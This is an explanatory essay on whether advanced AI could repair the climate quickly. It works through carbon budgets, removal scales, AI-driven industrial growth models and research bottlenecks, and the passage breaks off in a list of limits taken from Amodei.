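# Could advanced AI repair the climate quickly? The physical and deployment limits

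## What repairing the climate would require

Carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels, deforestation and industry is the main cause of current climate change, and other greenhouse gases such as methane and nitrous oxide add to it. By 2024 human activity had warmed the planet by 1.36°C, according to *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget*, a paper in *Nature*. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set out to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) now expects the world to pass 1.5°C within a few years. It expects warming of at least 1.8°C even if every country keeps its promises, as Dave Levitan reported in SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C* (2026).

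Climate repair means stopping global warming and then lowering the temperature or the concentration of CO2 in the air. Some people expect advanced AI to make this quick, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of the best human researchers and engineers, in many copies and at low cost. Whether it could depends partly on what it could discover and partly on how many tonnes of CO2 people would have to avoid emitting or remove from the air.

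### Stock and flow

Warming depends on the total amount people have emitted since industrialisation, and each year's emissions add to that total. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, the planet would keep warming, but about half as fast.

The flow is about 43 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) of CO2 a year. *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, of the latest annual international accounting of CO2, gives a projection of 43.3 Gt for 2026. Fossil fuels account for 38.2 Gt of that, and changes in land use such as deforestation account for the other 5.1 Gt. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% this year, which will have almost no effect on the stock.

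Scientists usually give the amount of CO2 in the air as a concentration, in parts per million (ppm), so it helps to know how many tonnes one ppm represents. *2025 Global Carbon Budget* (2025), a blog post that tabulates the previous year's Budget, reports that the air gained 312 Gt of carbon between 1750 and 2024, equal to 147 ppm. A carbon atom weighs 12 units and a CO2 molecule 44, so each tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of CO2. Multiplying 312 by 3.67 and dividing by 147 gives about 7.8 Gt of CO2 per ppm.

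Adding 7.8 Gt of CO2 to the air raises its concentration by 1 ppm, so the 43.3 Gt emitted in a year would raise it by 5.6 ppm if all of it stayed there. The rise that CSIRO reports for 2026 is only 2.2 ppm, to 427.7 ppm, because plants, soils and seawater absorb much of what people emit. Over the past decade the land took up 22% of emissions and the ocean 27%, though the land's share varies a good deal with the weather. If machines removed 7.8 Gt from the air, the concentration would fall by 1 ppm at first, then rise part of the way back as the land and ocean absorbed less CO2 or released some of what they hold.

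Temperature follows the running total of emissions because much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so this year's emissions add to the effect of all earlier ones. The relationship is close to a straight line because two other effects offset each other. Each additional tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before it, but as the total grows, the land and ocean take up a smaller share, so more of each tonne stays in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that each 1,000 Gt of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. *Overshoot* (Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2025), a review of what it would take to exceed 1.5°C and come back, cites this estimate.

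Warming of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt of CO2 fits the record fairly well. By 2024 people had emitted 752 Gt of carbon, or about 2,760 Gt of CO2, which at that rate would cause 1.24°C of warming. Human-caused warming was 1.36°C, and the net effect of other gases and air pollution plausibly explains the difference. At the same rate, this year's 43.3 Gt of CO2 would add about 0.02°C.

At net zero, removals equal emissions, so the running total stops growing. Warming then roughly stops as well, because two slow processes nearly cancel. The land and ocean keep absorbing CO2, which weakens the heat-trapping, while the deep ocean keeps catching up with the warming that has already happened at the surface. Reisinger and colleagues estimate that the remainder could be up to 0.3°C of warming or cooling over the following half-century, which is as large as the gap between UNEP's 1.8°C and 1.5°C.

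### From tonnes to degrees

To lower the temperature, removals must exceed emissions, a condition called net negative, so that the running total of CO2 emissions shrinks. If the linear relationship between that total and warming also holds in reverse, cooling by 0.1°C would require a net removal of about 220 Gt (0.1°C divided by 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt). The IPCC's range for the slope gives 160 to 370 Gt.

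So about 220 Gt of net removal would produce about 0.1°C of cooling. SWP's *Overshoot* (2025), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, equates that amount to roughly five years of today's emissions, or 100 years of today's removal. Oliver Geden and Andy Reisinger, who wrote the paper, also worked on the review, so its agreement with the review is not an independent check. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* for 2025 also gives five years of emissions per 0.1°C, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

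The table applies the central figure to different rates of net removal. The 0.3°C column is for a return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C, which requires net removal of about 660 Gt.

| Net removal per year | Years to cool by 0.1°C | Years to cool by 0.3°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Gt (today's removal, if all emissions had ended) | 100 | 300 |
| 8.75 Gt | 25 | 75 |
| 20 Gt | 11 | 33 |
| 43.3 Gt (today's emissions in reverse) | 5 | 15 |

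The bottom row would require an industry that removes as much CO2 each year as the world now emits. Even with no remaining emissions, it would need 15 years. The removal rate must be net of any remaining emissions, so if factories, aircraft and farms still emit 5 Gt a year, the first 5 Gt removed each year only holds the temperature steady.

Some studies suggest that removing a tonne cools by a different amount than emitting one warms, so the line may not be symmetrical. Others found no discernible difference in temperature between worlds that reached the same cumulative total with and without an overshoot. Reisinger and colleagues judge any asymmetry likely to be small, and it is probably too small to matter for whether repair takes ten years or a hundred. The uncertainty in the line's slope, which spans more than a factor of two, matters more.

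Forests absorb extra CO2 simply because there is more of it in the air, and the tonnes-to-temperature rule already includes that uptake. Many governments count it again as their own removal when it happens on land they manage. Reisinger and colleagues warn that, with this way of counting, the world could declare net zero while the temperature kept rising.

Lowering the temperature also would not undo all the effects of warming. Arctic sea ice should recover with a lag of years to decades, but sea level will stay elevated for thousands of years, and extinct species will not come back. The CO2 concentration can also fall without the planet cooling. It would start to decline before the world reached net zero, as the land and ocean kept absorbing earlier emissions, while the temperature was still near its peak.

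### Three routes

People can cut emissions, remove CO2 or reflect sunlight. Each acts on a different part of the problem, but many imprecise claims about "fixing" the climate treat them as substitutes.

Cutting emissions reduces the flow of CO2 into the atmosphere. Fossil fuels account for 88% of that flow, so this mostly means generating clean energy and replacing the power stations, vehicles, boilers and furnaces that burn coal, oil and gas. Ending emissions completely would stop the warming, but by itself would leave the temperature roughly where it was on the day they ended. Methane is a partial exception. It breaks down much faster than CO2, so the warming it causes depends on the recent rate of emissions rather than the running total, and a lasting cut brings some cooling. That cooling can't exceed the warming that short-lived pollutants like methane were causing at the peak.

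Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) reduces the stock of CO2 already in the atmosphere. Geden, Gidden and colleagues set out three conditions for it in *Introduction* (2026), the opening chapter of the third *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report: the CO2 must come from the atmosphere, the storage must be durable, and the removal must result from human activity on top of natural processes. A coal plant that buries its own CO2 fails the first condition because it only avoids an emission. A machine that captures CO2 from the air to make jet fuel fails the second because burning the fuel returns the CO2 to the air. Conventional CDR mostly uses forests and soils. Novel CDR includes biochar (charred plant matter added to soil), bioenergy plants that capture and bury their CO2, the spreading of crushed rock that reacts with CO2, and direct air capture, in which machines separate CO2 from the air, usually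 for burial underground.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, without reducing CO2 emissions or the CO2 already in the air. The leading proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where they would send a little sunlight back to space. This could lower the global temperature far faster than removing CO2 could, but the cooling would last only as long as somebody kept renewing the particles.

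Reflecting sunlight would also do almost nothing to reduce ocean acidification. CO2 that dissolves in seawater forms a weak acid, which makes it harder for corals, shellfish and some plankton to build their shells and skeletons. The acidity depends on how much CO2 is in the air, which dimming the sun does not directly change. The oceans would therefore be more acidic if reflected sunlight held warming to 1.5°C than if CO2 removal did. Janos Pasztor, former director of the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, told SRM360 that nobody promotes the method as a solution, and that at best it could limit the rise in temperature while emission cuts and CO2 removal take effect.

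### Removal today and the gap to 2050

The third edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden et al., 2026) puts current removal at 2.2 Gt a year, about 5% of gross CO2 emissions. Conventional methods account for 99.9% of this removal, and China and the United States contribute the most, ahead of the EU, Brazil and Russia. Novel methods together remove 0.002 Gt, or about two million tonnes, almost all of it through biochar and bioenergy with carbon capture. Direct air capture, often the first method people think of when they imagine a technological fix, contributes very little.

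The total could be slightly larger under other accounting rules. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) reports a further 330 million tonnes a year separately. This is carbon transferred into durable wood products from trees, which had already taken it out of the air.

In the most ambitious scenarios, where countries start deep emission cuts at once, carbon removal reaches 8.75 Gt a year by 2050. Countries have pledged 3.6 Gt, which leaves a gap of about 5.2 Gt. The gap is only 0.3 Gt in 2030. Most of it opens up later, when the scenarios rely on novel methods that hardly exist yet. Companies have announced plans totaling more than 5 Gt a year by 2050, but Edwards and colleagues consider the plans' credibility low. Novel removal is growing by about 40% a year from a very small base.

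The scenario chapter of the State of CDR report gives 8.75 Gt as a central figure, with scenarios ranging from 6.5 to 13.3 Gt. These scenarios also assume large emission cuts, which do 84% of the cumulative work of reaching net zero, while removal does 16%. Warming peaks between 1.7 and 1.8°C, and delaying ambitious climate action by ten years raises the peak by about 0.15°C. Some of the removal in 2050 only balances continuing emissions, so the net removal that cools the planet is smaller.

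At 8.75 Gt of removal a year, undoing a single year of emissions at today's rate would take five years, so cutting emissions matters more than removal. UNEP's 2026 report *Limiting Overshoot* concludes that even optimistic growth in removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. According to Argus Media, UNEP also found that removal can credibly help bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100 only if the peak stays well below 2°C.

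These projections do not assume advanced AI. Because they are calibrated on past technologies, they might be a poor guide if AI could design better capture plants and automated factories could build thousands of them. Even then, 0.1°C of cooling by removal would require capturing and storing about 220 Gt of CO2.

"Could AI fix the climate quickly?" is too vague to answer, because the three routes have different endpoints. The first ends when several gigatonnes of CO2 are being removed each year, the second when the world has a clean energy system and the 38 Gt of fossil emissions are close to zero, and the third when people have the temperature under deliberate control, by whatever means. For each route, the question is how many years would pass between the arrival of advanced AI and that endpoint.

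## The case that advanced AI would make repair fast

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, suggested in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that AI might offer a solution to the climate crisis. Noah Gordon discussed the interview in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026). Huang has made similar claims for years, according to DeSmog's *Nvidia CEO Praises Trump Energy Chief* (2025). Bill Gates has said that AI "will make it easier to fight climate change", a claim that The Nation (2026) quoted and disputed.

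Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future when they choose what to work on, made an earlier and bolder version of this argument. They expected the worst effects of warming after 2050 and thought that advanced AI would probably arrive first. They argued that either the AI would go badly wrong, and the climate would no longer be the main worry, or automated labour would build enough carbon capture plants for people to choose the CO2 concentration they want. This leaves out at least one other outcome, in which the AI works well but its owners use it for something else.

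Spelled out, the argument for quick repair has four premises:

1. Advanced AI supplies as much research labour as anyone cares to pay for, so better capture plants, solar cells and batteries arrive sooner.
2. The same AI can control robots, so it supplies physical labour as well.
3. Factories that need no human workers can put nearly all their output into building more factories, mines and robots, so physical output doubles every year or two.
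4. After several doublings, capture plants and solar farms are cheap and plentiful.

The third premise matters more here than the first, although the first gets most of the attention. Even a perfectly designed capture plant removes no CO2 until somebody builds it.

### Why output would accelerate

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the economic arguments for and against the third premise. It defines explosive growth as world output rising in one year to at least 30% above its previous peak, roughly ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries.

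If the owner of a workshop with ten workers and ten machines buys ten more machines, output rises only a little, because nobody is free to run them. If the owner also hires ten more workers, output doubles. A whole economy can't add workers this way, because its workforce grows only as fast as its population. With the number of workers nearly fixed, each new machine adds less output than the one before.

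AI that can replace workers would remove this limit. Output could then pay for more labour as well as more machines, and if both double, output doubles and leaves twice as much to invest in the next round. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even with no new technology, growth would pass 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save and invest. From 2023 chip prices and a central estimate of how much computing a human brain does, they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country.

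The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as estimated, c becomes $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which matters for climate repair because most of the work is physical.

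New ideas could make growth accelerate, because every workshop in the world can use the same design at once, whereas each needs its own machines. Erdil and Besiroglu model output as Y = AK^β, where K is the stock of machines (including AI workers) and A is the level of technology. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r, and estimates from US data put r at about 0.32. If β + r is greater than 1, doubling both machines and research effort eventually more than doubles output, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is 0.9, for example, output would grow by a factor of 2^1.22, or about 2.3.

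The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) disputes that value of r. Economists measured it while the number of researchers was growing slowly, and it might fall towards zero if billions of AI researchers worked on the same problems. The essay also argues that gains in one industry need not produce gains across the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows eventually runs out of customers, and its methods may not help anyone make hamburgers.

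These are good objections to growth that keeps accelerating, but they are weaker against fast, steady growth, because the $150,000 calculation assumes no new ideas. Climate repair doesn't need accelerating growth either, since six doublings at a constant rate would multiply output by 64.

Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, and point out that England failed to stop people from smuggling out its new textile machines and blueprints in the early Industrial Revolution. But they caution against confidence in the estimate, because it relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

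### How quickly robots could multiply

A growth model that represents all machines with a single variable can't show whether real factories could copy themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar define an industrial explosion as a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note they describe as rough, they use what machines cost and produce today to try to estimate how fast this would happen. They expect it to happen in three stages.

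In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones and get real-time advice, while AI plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply gains of about 2 from better individual work, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs, and round the result to a tenfold rise in physical output. This stage needs no robots, so it could help people install solar panels and heat pumps early on. The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average one, but part of that lead may come from newer equipment or better products, which AI advice to workers would not provide.

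Autonomous robot factories come second. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI supplied all the skill.

One method starts from what existing factories produce. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital they used. If they put all of that value into more physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better control by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

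The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as productively as the best workers might do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the factory already exists. A robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories built in weeks, and today they take one or two years. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper planning and engineering lowers it to about one year.

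Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but they rely on large adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar chose by judgement. They also speak more loosely of "a few years" for the real world. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at some point, so a one-year doubling would be somewhat faster than these precedents. Robots would also get cheaper with experience, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

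The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure and double in number in days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which proves that such replication is possible. But nobody knows how to design a machine that replicates this way and also builds useful things, so the case for quick repair is stronger without this stage.

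### Measuring growth from what industries buy

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses much more detailed data. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

Binder supports the second premise, that such AI would also give us robot workers, by pointing out that people have operated machines from a distance since the 1940s, to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. The hardware has long been able to do skilled work when a skilled person controls it. Robots have lacked a cheap controller, and AI that could do every remote job could be one.

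To estimate how fast an economy of such machines could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for instance, lists the electricity, ore and machining that smelters bought in a year. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

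The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. An invented economy with only two kinds of machine shows how:

- A factory machine builds one new machine a year, of either kind.
- A solar farm powers four factory machines.
- Each year, 5% of all machines wear out.

With 80 factory machines and 20 solar farms, all the factory machines can run. In the first year they build 80 machines and 5 wear out, so the total rises from 100 to 175. If the owners keep the same proportions, the total reaches 306 after two years and 536 after three. It grows 75% a year, doubling every 15 months.

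No mix grows faster than 80 factory machines and 20 solar farms. With 90 factory machines and 10 solar farms, there is power for only 40 of the machines, so 50 stand idle. With 60 factory machines and 40 solar farms, only 60 machines can run, and much of the power is wasted. Von Neumann's maximum is the growth rate at the 80-20 mix.

For hundreds of industries the same condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

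Here x lists the output of every industry, Ax is the material and energy the industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The maximum is the largest g for which every industry's output covers all three.

Binder applied this to the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, after replacing all human labour with robots and computer chips. In the calculation, output doubled roughly every year. Tables for other advanced economies gave similar results. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive changed little, because they are a small part of the total.

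| Binder's assumption | Doubling time of physical output |
|---|---|
| 2017 US methods, all surplus reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building extra factories would be pointless without workers to run them.

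For climate repair, the last row of the table matters most. The one-year figure is for an economy that still burns fossil fuels as American industry did in 2017, so its emissions would double along with its output. An industry meant to repair the climate would have to grow at the slower rate, at least at today's clean energy costs.

### The first ten years

The maximum rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. It has plenty of shops, houses and offices but few robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Binder modelled the change with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables. In this model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in two more, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

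The two-machine economy shows why the first doubling is slow. Suppose it starts with 20 solar farms. Eighteen supply households, and human workers from those households maintain these farms. The other 2 power 8 factory machines. This automated part grows by 75% a year, but it starts out much smaller than the rest, so the total number of solar farms takes 4.3 years to reach 40, and then less than two more to reach 80. The starting numbers are arbitrary, so the similarity of these times to Binder's is not evidence for his result, but the mechanism is similar.

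If electricity generation reaches four times today's level after six years and then doubles every one to two years, it would be 16 to 64 times today's level after ten. This potential growth is the strongest reason to take the case for quick repair seriously. Even a 16-fold increase would make very energy-intensive removal methods feasible. But the four-year figure is also based on 2017 methods, so a build-out that avoided fossil fuels would probably start more slowly.

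The boom could make climate repair more expensive for the first few years. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Carbon capture plants would need much the same steel, pumps and electricians as robot factories, which could offer investors far better returns.

### What the growth models leave out

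Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work in mining, construction and manufacturing, and that owners reinvest most of the output. He assumes no improvement in technology, which makes his estimate cautious in one respect, since AI on this scale would surely improve production methods. He treats minerals as a minor constraint and expects only cheap oil to run short. He argues that if some tasks still need people, workers could move to them from all the automated ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers.

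He also measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. This partly answers another objection from the Foundation for American Innovation, that profits would collapse and investment would stop if nobody wanted what the machines produced. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand would not run out during the first three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on what governments and owners wanted, including whether they wanted to remove CO2.

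None of these models includes a capture plant. In the growth equation a capture plant counts as consumption, because it uses steel and power but doesn't help build the next factory. Building capture plants early therefore slows growth and can leave fewer of them later, as the two-machine economy shows. Suppose it starts with 100 machines. If its owners put half of each year's output into capture plants, they have about 400 capture plants after five years. If they build only factory machines and solar farms for four years, then put all output beyond replacements into capture plants in the fifth, they have about 700, and twice as many other machines as in the first case.

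So the fastest way to build a very large removal industry might be to build almost none of it for the first several years. Although fast growth makes removal affordable, it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for it. Owners who put off removal once to grow faster would have the same reason to put it off the next year, and competition between states would strengthen that reason.

Binder expects the biggest constraints to be political. He thinks regulation would slow the build-out but not stop it, because some country would allow the robots and grow rich. That is a good reason to expect robots somewhere, but a weaker reason to expect them everywhere climate repair needs them, because allowing robots in one country does not replace the boilers and power stations in another that does not allow them.

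### Two denials of the premise

All of this depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and calls the expectation that companies will soon build AGI baseless. Its main argument is that nobody can give a precise roadmap. AI companies are counting on AI systems to work out how to build it, but if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to think their machines will. Progress might need breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made.

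Engineers had no precise roadmap to today's AI systems ten years ago, so the lack of a roadmap now is weaker evidence against further progress than Hattiangadi and colleagues think. Binder notes that AI has since begun to prove long-open mathematical conjectures, and that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Hattiangadi and colleagues also discuss a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which finds that AI research is already highly automated and predicts full automation by 2028. That date could easily be wrong, but it is hard to deny that there is evidence for the trend.

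Their second argument is that even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, there is little reason to think it would come soon enough. Emissions would have to fall by 18% before the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the race to build AGI is meanwhile increasing demand for fossil power.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of damage. At today's rate of emissions, waiting ten years for advanced AI would add about 0.2°C of warming and require roughly 430 Gt of extra removal to undo. That is a large amount, but an automated industry of the size Binder describes could conceivably remove it. Such an industry could not bring back extinct species or quickly lower sea levels. Hattiangadi and colleagues are right about those losses, and even someone who fully expected advanced AI by 2035 would have good reason to cut emissions now.

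In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, accepts that superintelligence will arrive but argues that it would not help. He imagines a conversation in 2035 with a superintelligence that has cost $15 trillion. Asked how to stop the warming, it recommends decarbonising the economy, which would take more than $6 trillion of investment a year. People had known this since the early 2020s. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem" and not an information problem.

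This objection is strong if advanced AI only gives advice. It is weaker against the industrial version of the case, in which AI also does the work. The $6 trillion pays largely for equipment and for people to make and install it. If robots made the equipment and its installation far cheaper, the same result would take less political will. Solar power has already spread because it became cheaper, even in countries whose governments care little about the climate.

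But the reply works better for clean energy than for carbon removal. The owner of a cheap solar farm can sell the electricity, while someone who pays to bury a tonne of CO2 gets a very small share of a benefit shared by the whole world, however cheap the machines become.

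## What faster research can and cannot shorten

Advanced AI would speed up the thinking needed to turn an idea for a climate technology into thousands of working machines, but much of the work is making things, waiting for results and building plants. Many of the technologies that climate repair would use are still at an early stage. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations.

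### One sorbent, from idea to fleet

In one kind of direct air capture plant, fans blow air over a sorbent, a solid that CO2 sticks to. When the sorbent is full, heat drives off the CO2 for burial, and the cycle starts again. A new sorbent could hold more CO2, release it with less heat or last longer, but physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to capture CO2.

Chemists first need a candidate material. Many are looking among metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), crystals of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links, with pores that can hold gas molecules. Far more MOFs are possible than anyone could make, so chemists screen them by computer. In 2025 researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and elsewhere published calculations of how the main gases in humid air stick to about 15,000 MOFs. AI models trained on such calculations can score new candidates much faster. AI can shorten this step more than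 any other because its pace depends on thinking and computing.

Making a candidate material is slower than predicting it. Google DeepMind's GNoME, an AI tool for discovering materials, identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, which Stern and colleagues put at over 45 times the number that scientists had found before. But when DeepMind announced the result in 2023, other laboratories had independently made only 736 of the crystals, about one in 3,000. Prediction can quickly outpace synthesis because a predicted structure doesn't come with a method for making it. The low share doesn't mean that the predictions were wrong, since nobody had tried to make most of the other crystals.

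Automated laboratories could narrow that gap. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders while AI chooses the recipes, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data argued that none of the 41 was a new material. The robots had worked quickly, but the software had misread many of the results, a mistake better AI could probably avoid. Robots can also run a hundred furnaces at once, but they can't shorten the time a powder needs to be heated, which may be twelve hours.

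The next step is ageing tests, because oxygen, water vapour and repeated heating gradually damage a sorbent. If a sorbent has to last three years, the most reliable test takes three years. Engineers can shorten the test by making conditions harsher. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10°C of warming, so a test run 30°C hotter might take an eighth of the time, or four and a half months. This works only if the extra heat speeds up the same damage that occurs in normal use. AI could design better tests and spot early signs of decay, but researchers would still need some long-run data to check that the short test predicts the right lifetime.

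A pilot plant then tests whether the sorbent, fans, seals and valves work together outdoors. Several pilots can run at the same time in different climates, but testing one through every season takes a year. AI could finish the engineering drawings for the first commercial plant in days, and the remaining time would go to manufacturing parts, pouring concrete and fixing faults during start-up. Designers need operating experience from existing plants to correct those plants' faults in later ones.

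The table divides each step into two kinds of time. The durations are invented round numbers, and real projects vary widely.

| Step | Thinking and design | Making, testing, building and running |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate material | 2 years | 0 |
| Synthesis | 1 year | 1 year |
| Ageing tests | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Pilot plant | 1 year | 2 years |
| First commercial plant | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
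| Two further generations of plants | 2 years | 5 years |
| Total | 8 years | 13 years |

If AI did the eight years of thinking a hundred times faster, that work would take about a month, but the whole path would only fall from 21 years to 13. If robots and better planning also halved the time needed for the physical work, the path would take about six and a half years. Developers could save more time by overlapping the steps, for example by building several pilot plants before the ageing tests had finished. Some of those plants would be useless, but a rich enough economy could afford the waste.

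### The weak-link formula

Economists call an essential step that is hard to speed up a weak link, or a bottleneck. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied with several co-authors how such steps would affect growth from AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output Y as a combination of the outputs of separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

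The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because σ is the same at every level of output. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

Suppose there are ten tasks and σ is ½. The formula then simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀). If every task starts with an output of 1, Y is 0.1. If AI raises the output of nine tasks a hundredfold and leaves the tenth unchanged, Y becomes 1/(0.09 + 1), or about 0.92, a 9.2-fold increase. The same arithmetic applies to a project with ten consecutive one-year steps. If AI made nine of them a hundred times faster, the project would take about 13 months instead of ten years.

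The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Nine tasks 100 times faster | Nine tasks infinitely fast | Nine tasks 100 times faster, the tenth twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× | 2× |
| 0.2 | 1.8× | 1.8× | 3.6× |
| 0.5 | 9.2× | 10× | 17× |
| 1 | 63× | no limit | 68× |

When σ is ½ or less, doubling the speed of the slow task helps much more than making the other nine infinitely fast. A laboratory that already has excellent AI would therefore gain more from a faster ageing test than from a more capable model.

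In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same kind of formula to research. If AI takes over some research tasks but no more after that, ideas arrive faster for a while, but in their main case long-run growth returns to its old rate. If AI takes over all research tasks, growth explodes. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a simple example where research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does only the summaries, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper.

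Aghion and colleagues also consider a case between these two, in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth rises permanently because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Binder's argument that workers could move to whatever still needed people relies on the same effect. It's a good reply for work that more people would speed up, such as pipetting or welding, but adding chemists can't make a sorbent age any faster.

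*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates weak links with the desktop computer, which has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s but has not made its users 100 million times more productive. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In the formula above, making half of the tasks unlimited gives the same result if σ is 0.2, but doubles output if σ is 0.5. The modest figure therefore depends on tasks being very hard to substitute for one another.

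Jones and Tonetti fit a fuller model to US data and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and the wide gap between them shows that the historical record settles little. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Both groups agree that growth could explode once machines can do the last essential tasks, but they disagree about how long that will take.

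Physical work is the obvious candidate for a task that resists automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that replacing an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. In its example, AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The delay of about 80 years follows from that assumed gap and from computing capacity that grows only 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year, the delay would be about 23 years. The example illustrates how physical work could lag, but it is a poor guide to when either kind of work would be automated.

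### Ways round the limits

The formula takes the list of tasks as given, whereas a clever engineer might find a way to do without one of them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers both possibilities. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would limit it, and compares the problem to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits:

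- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and materials take time to respond, and many experiments depend on the result of the one before.
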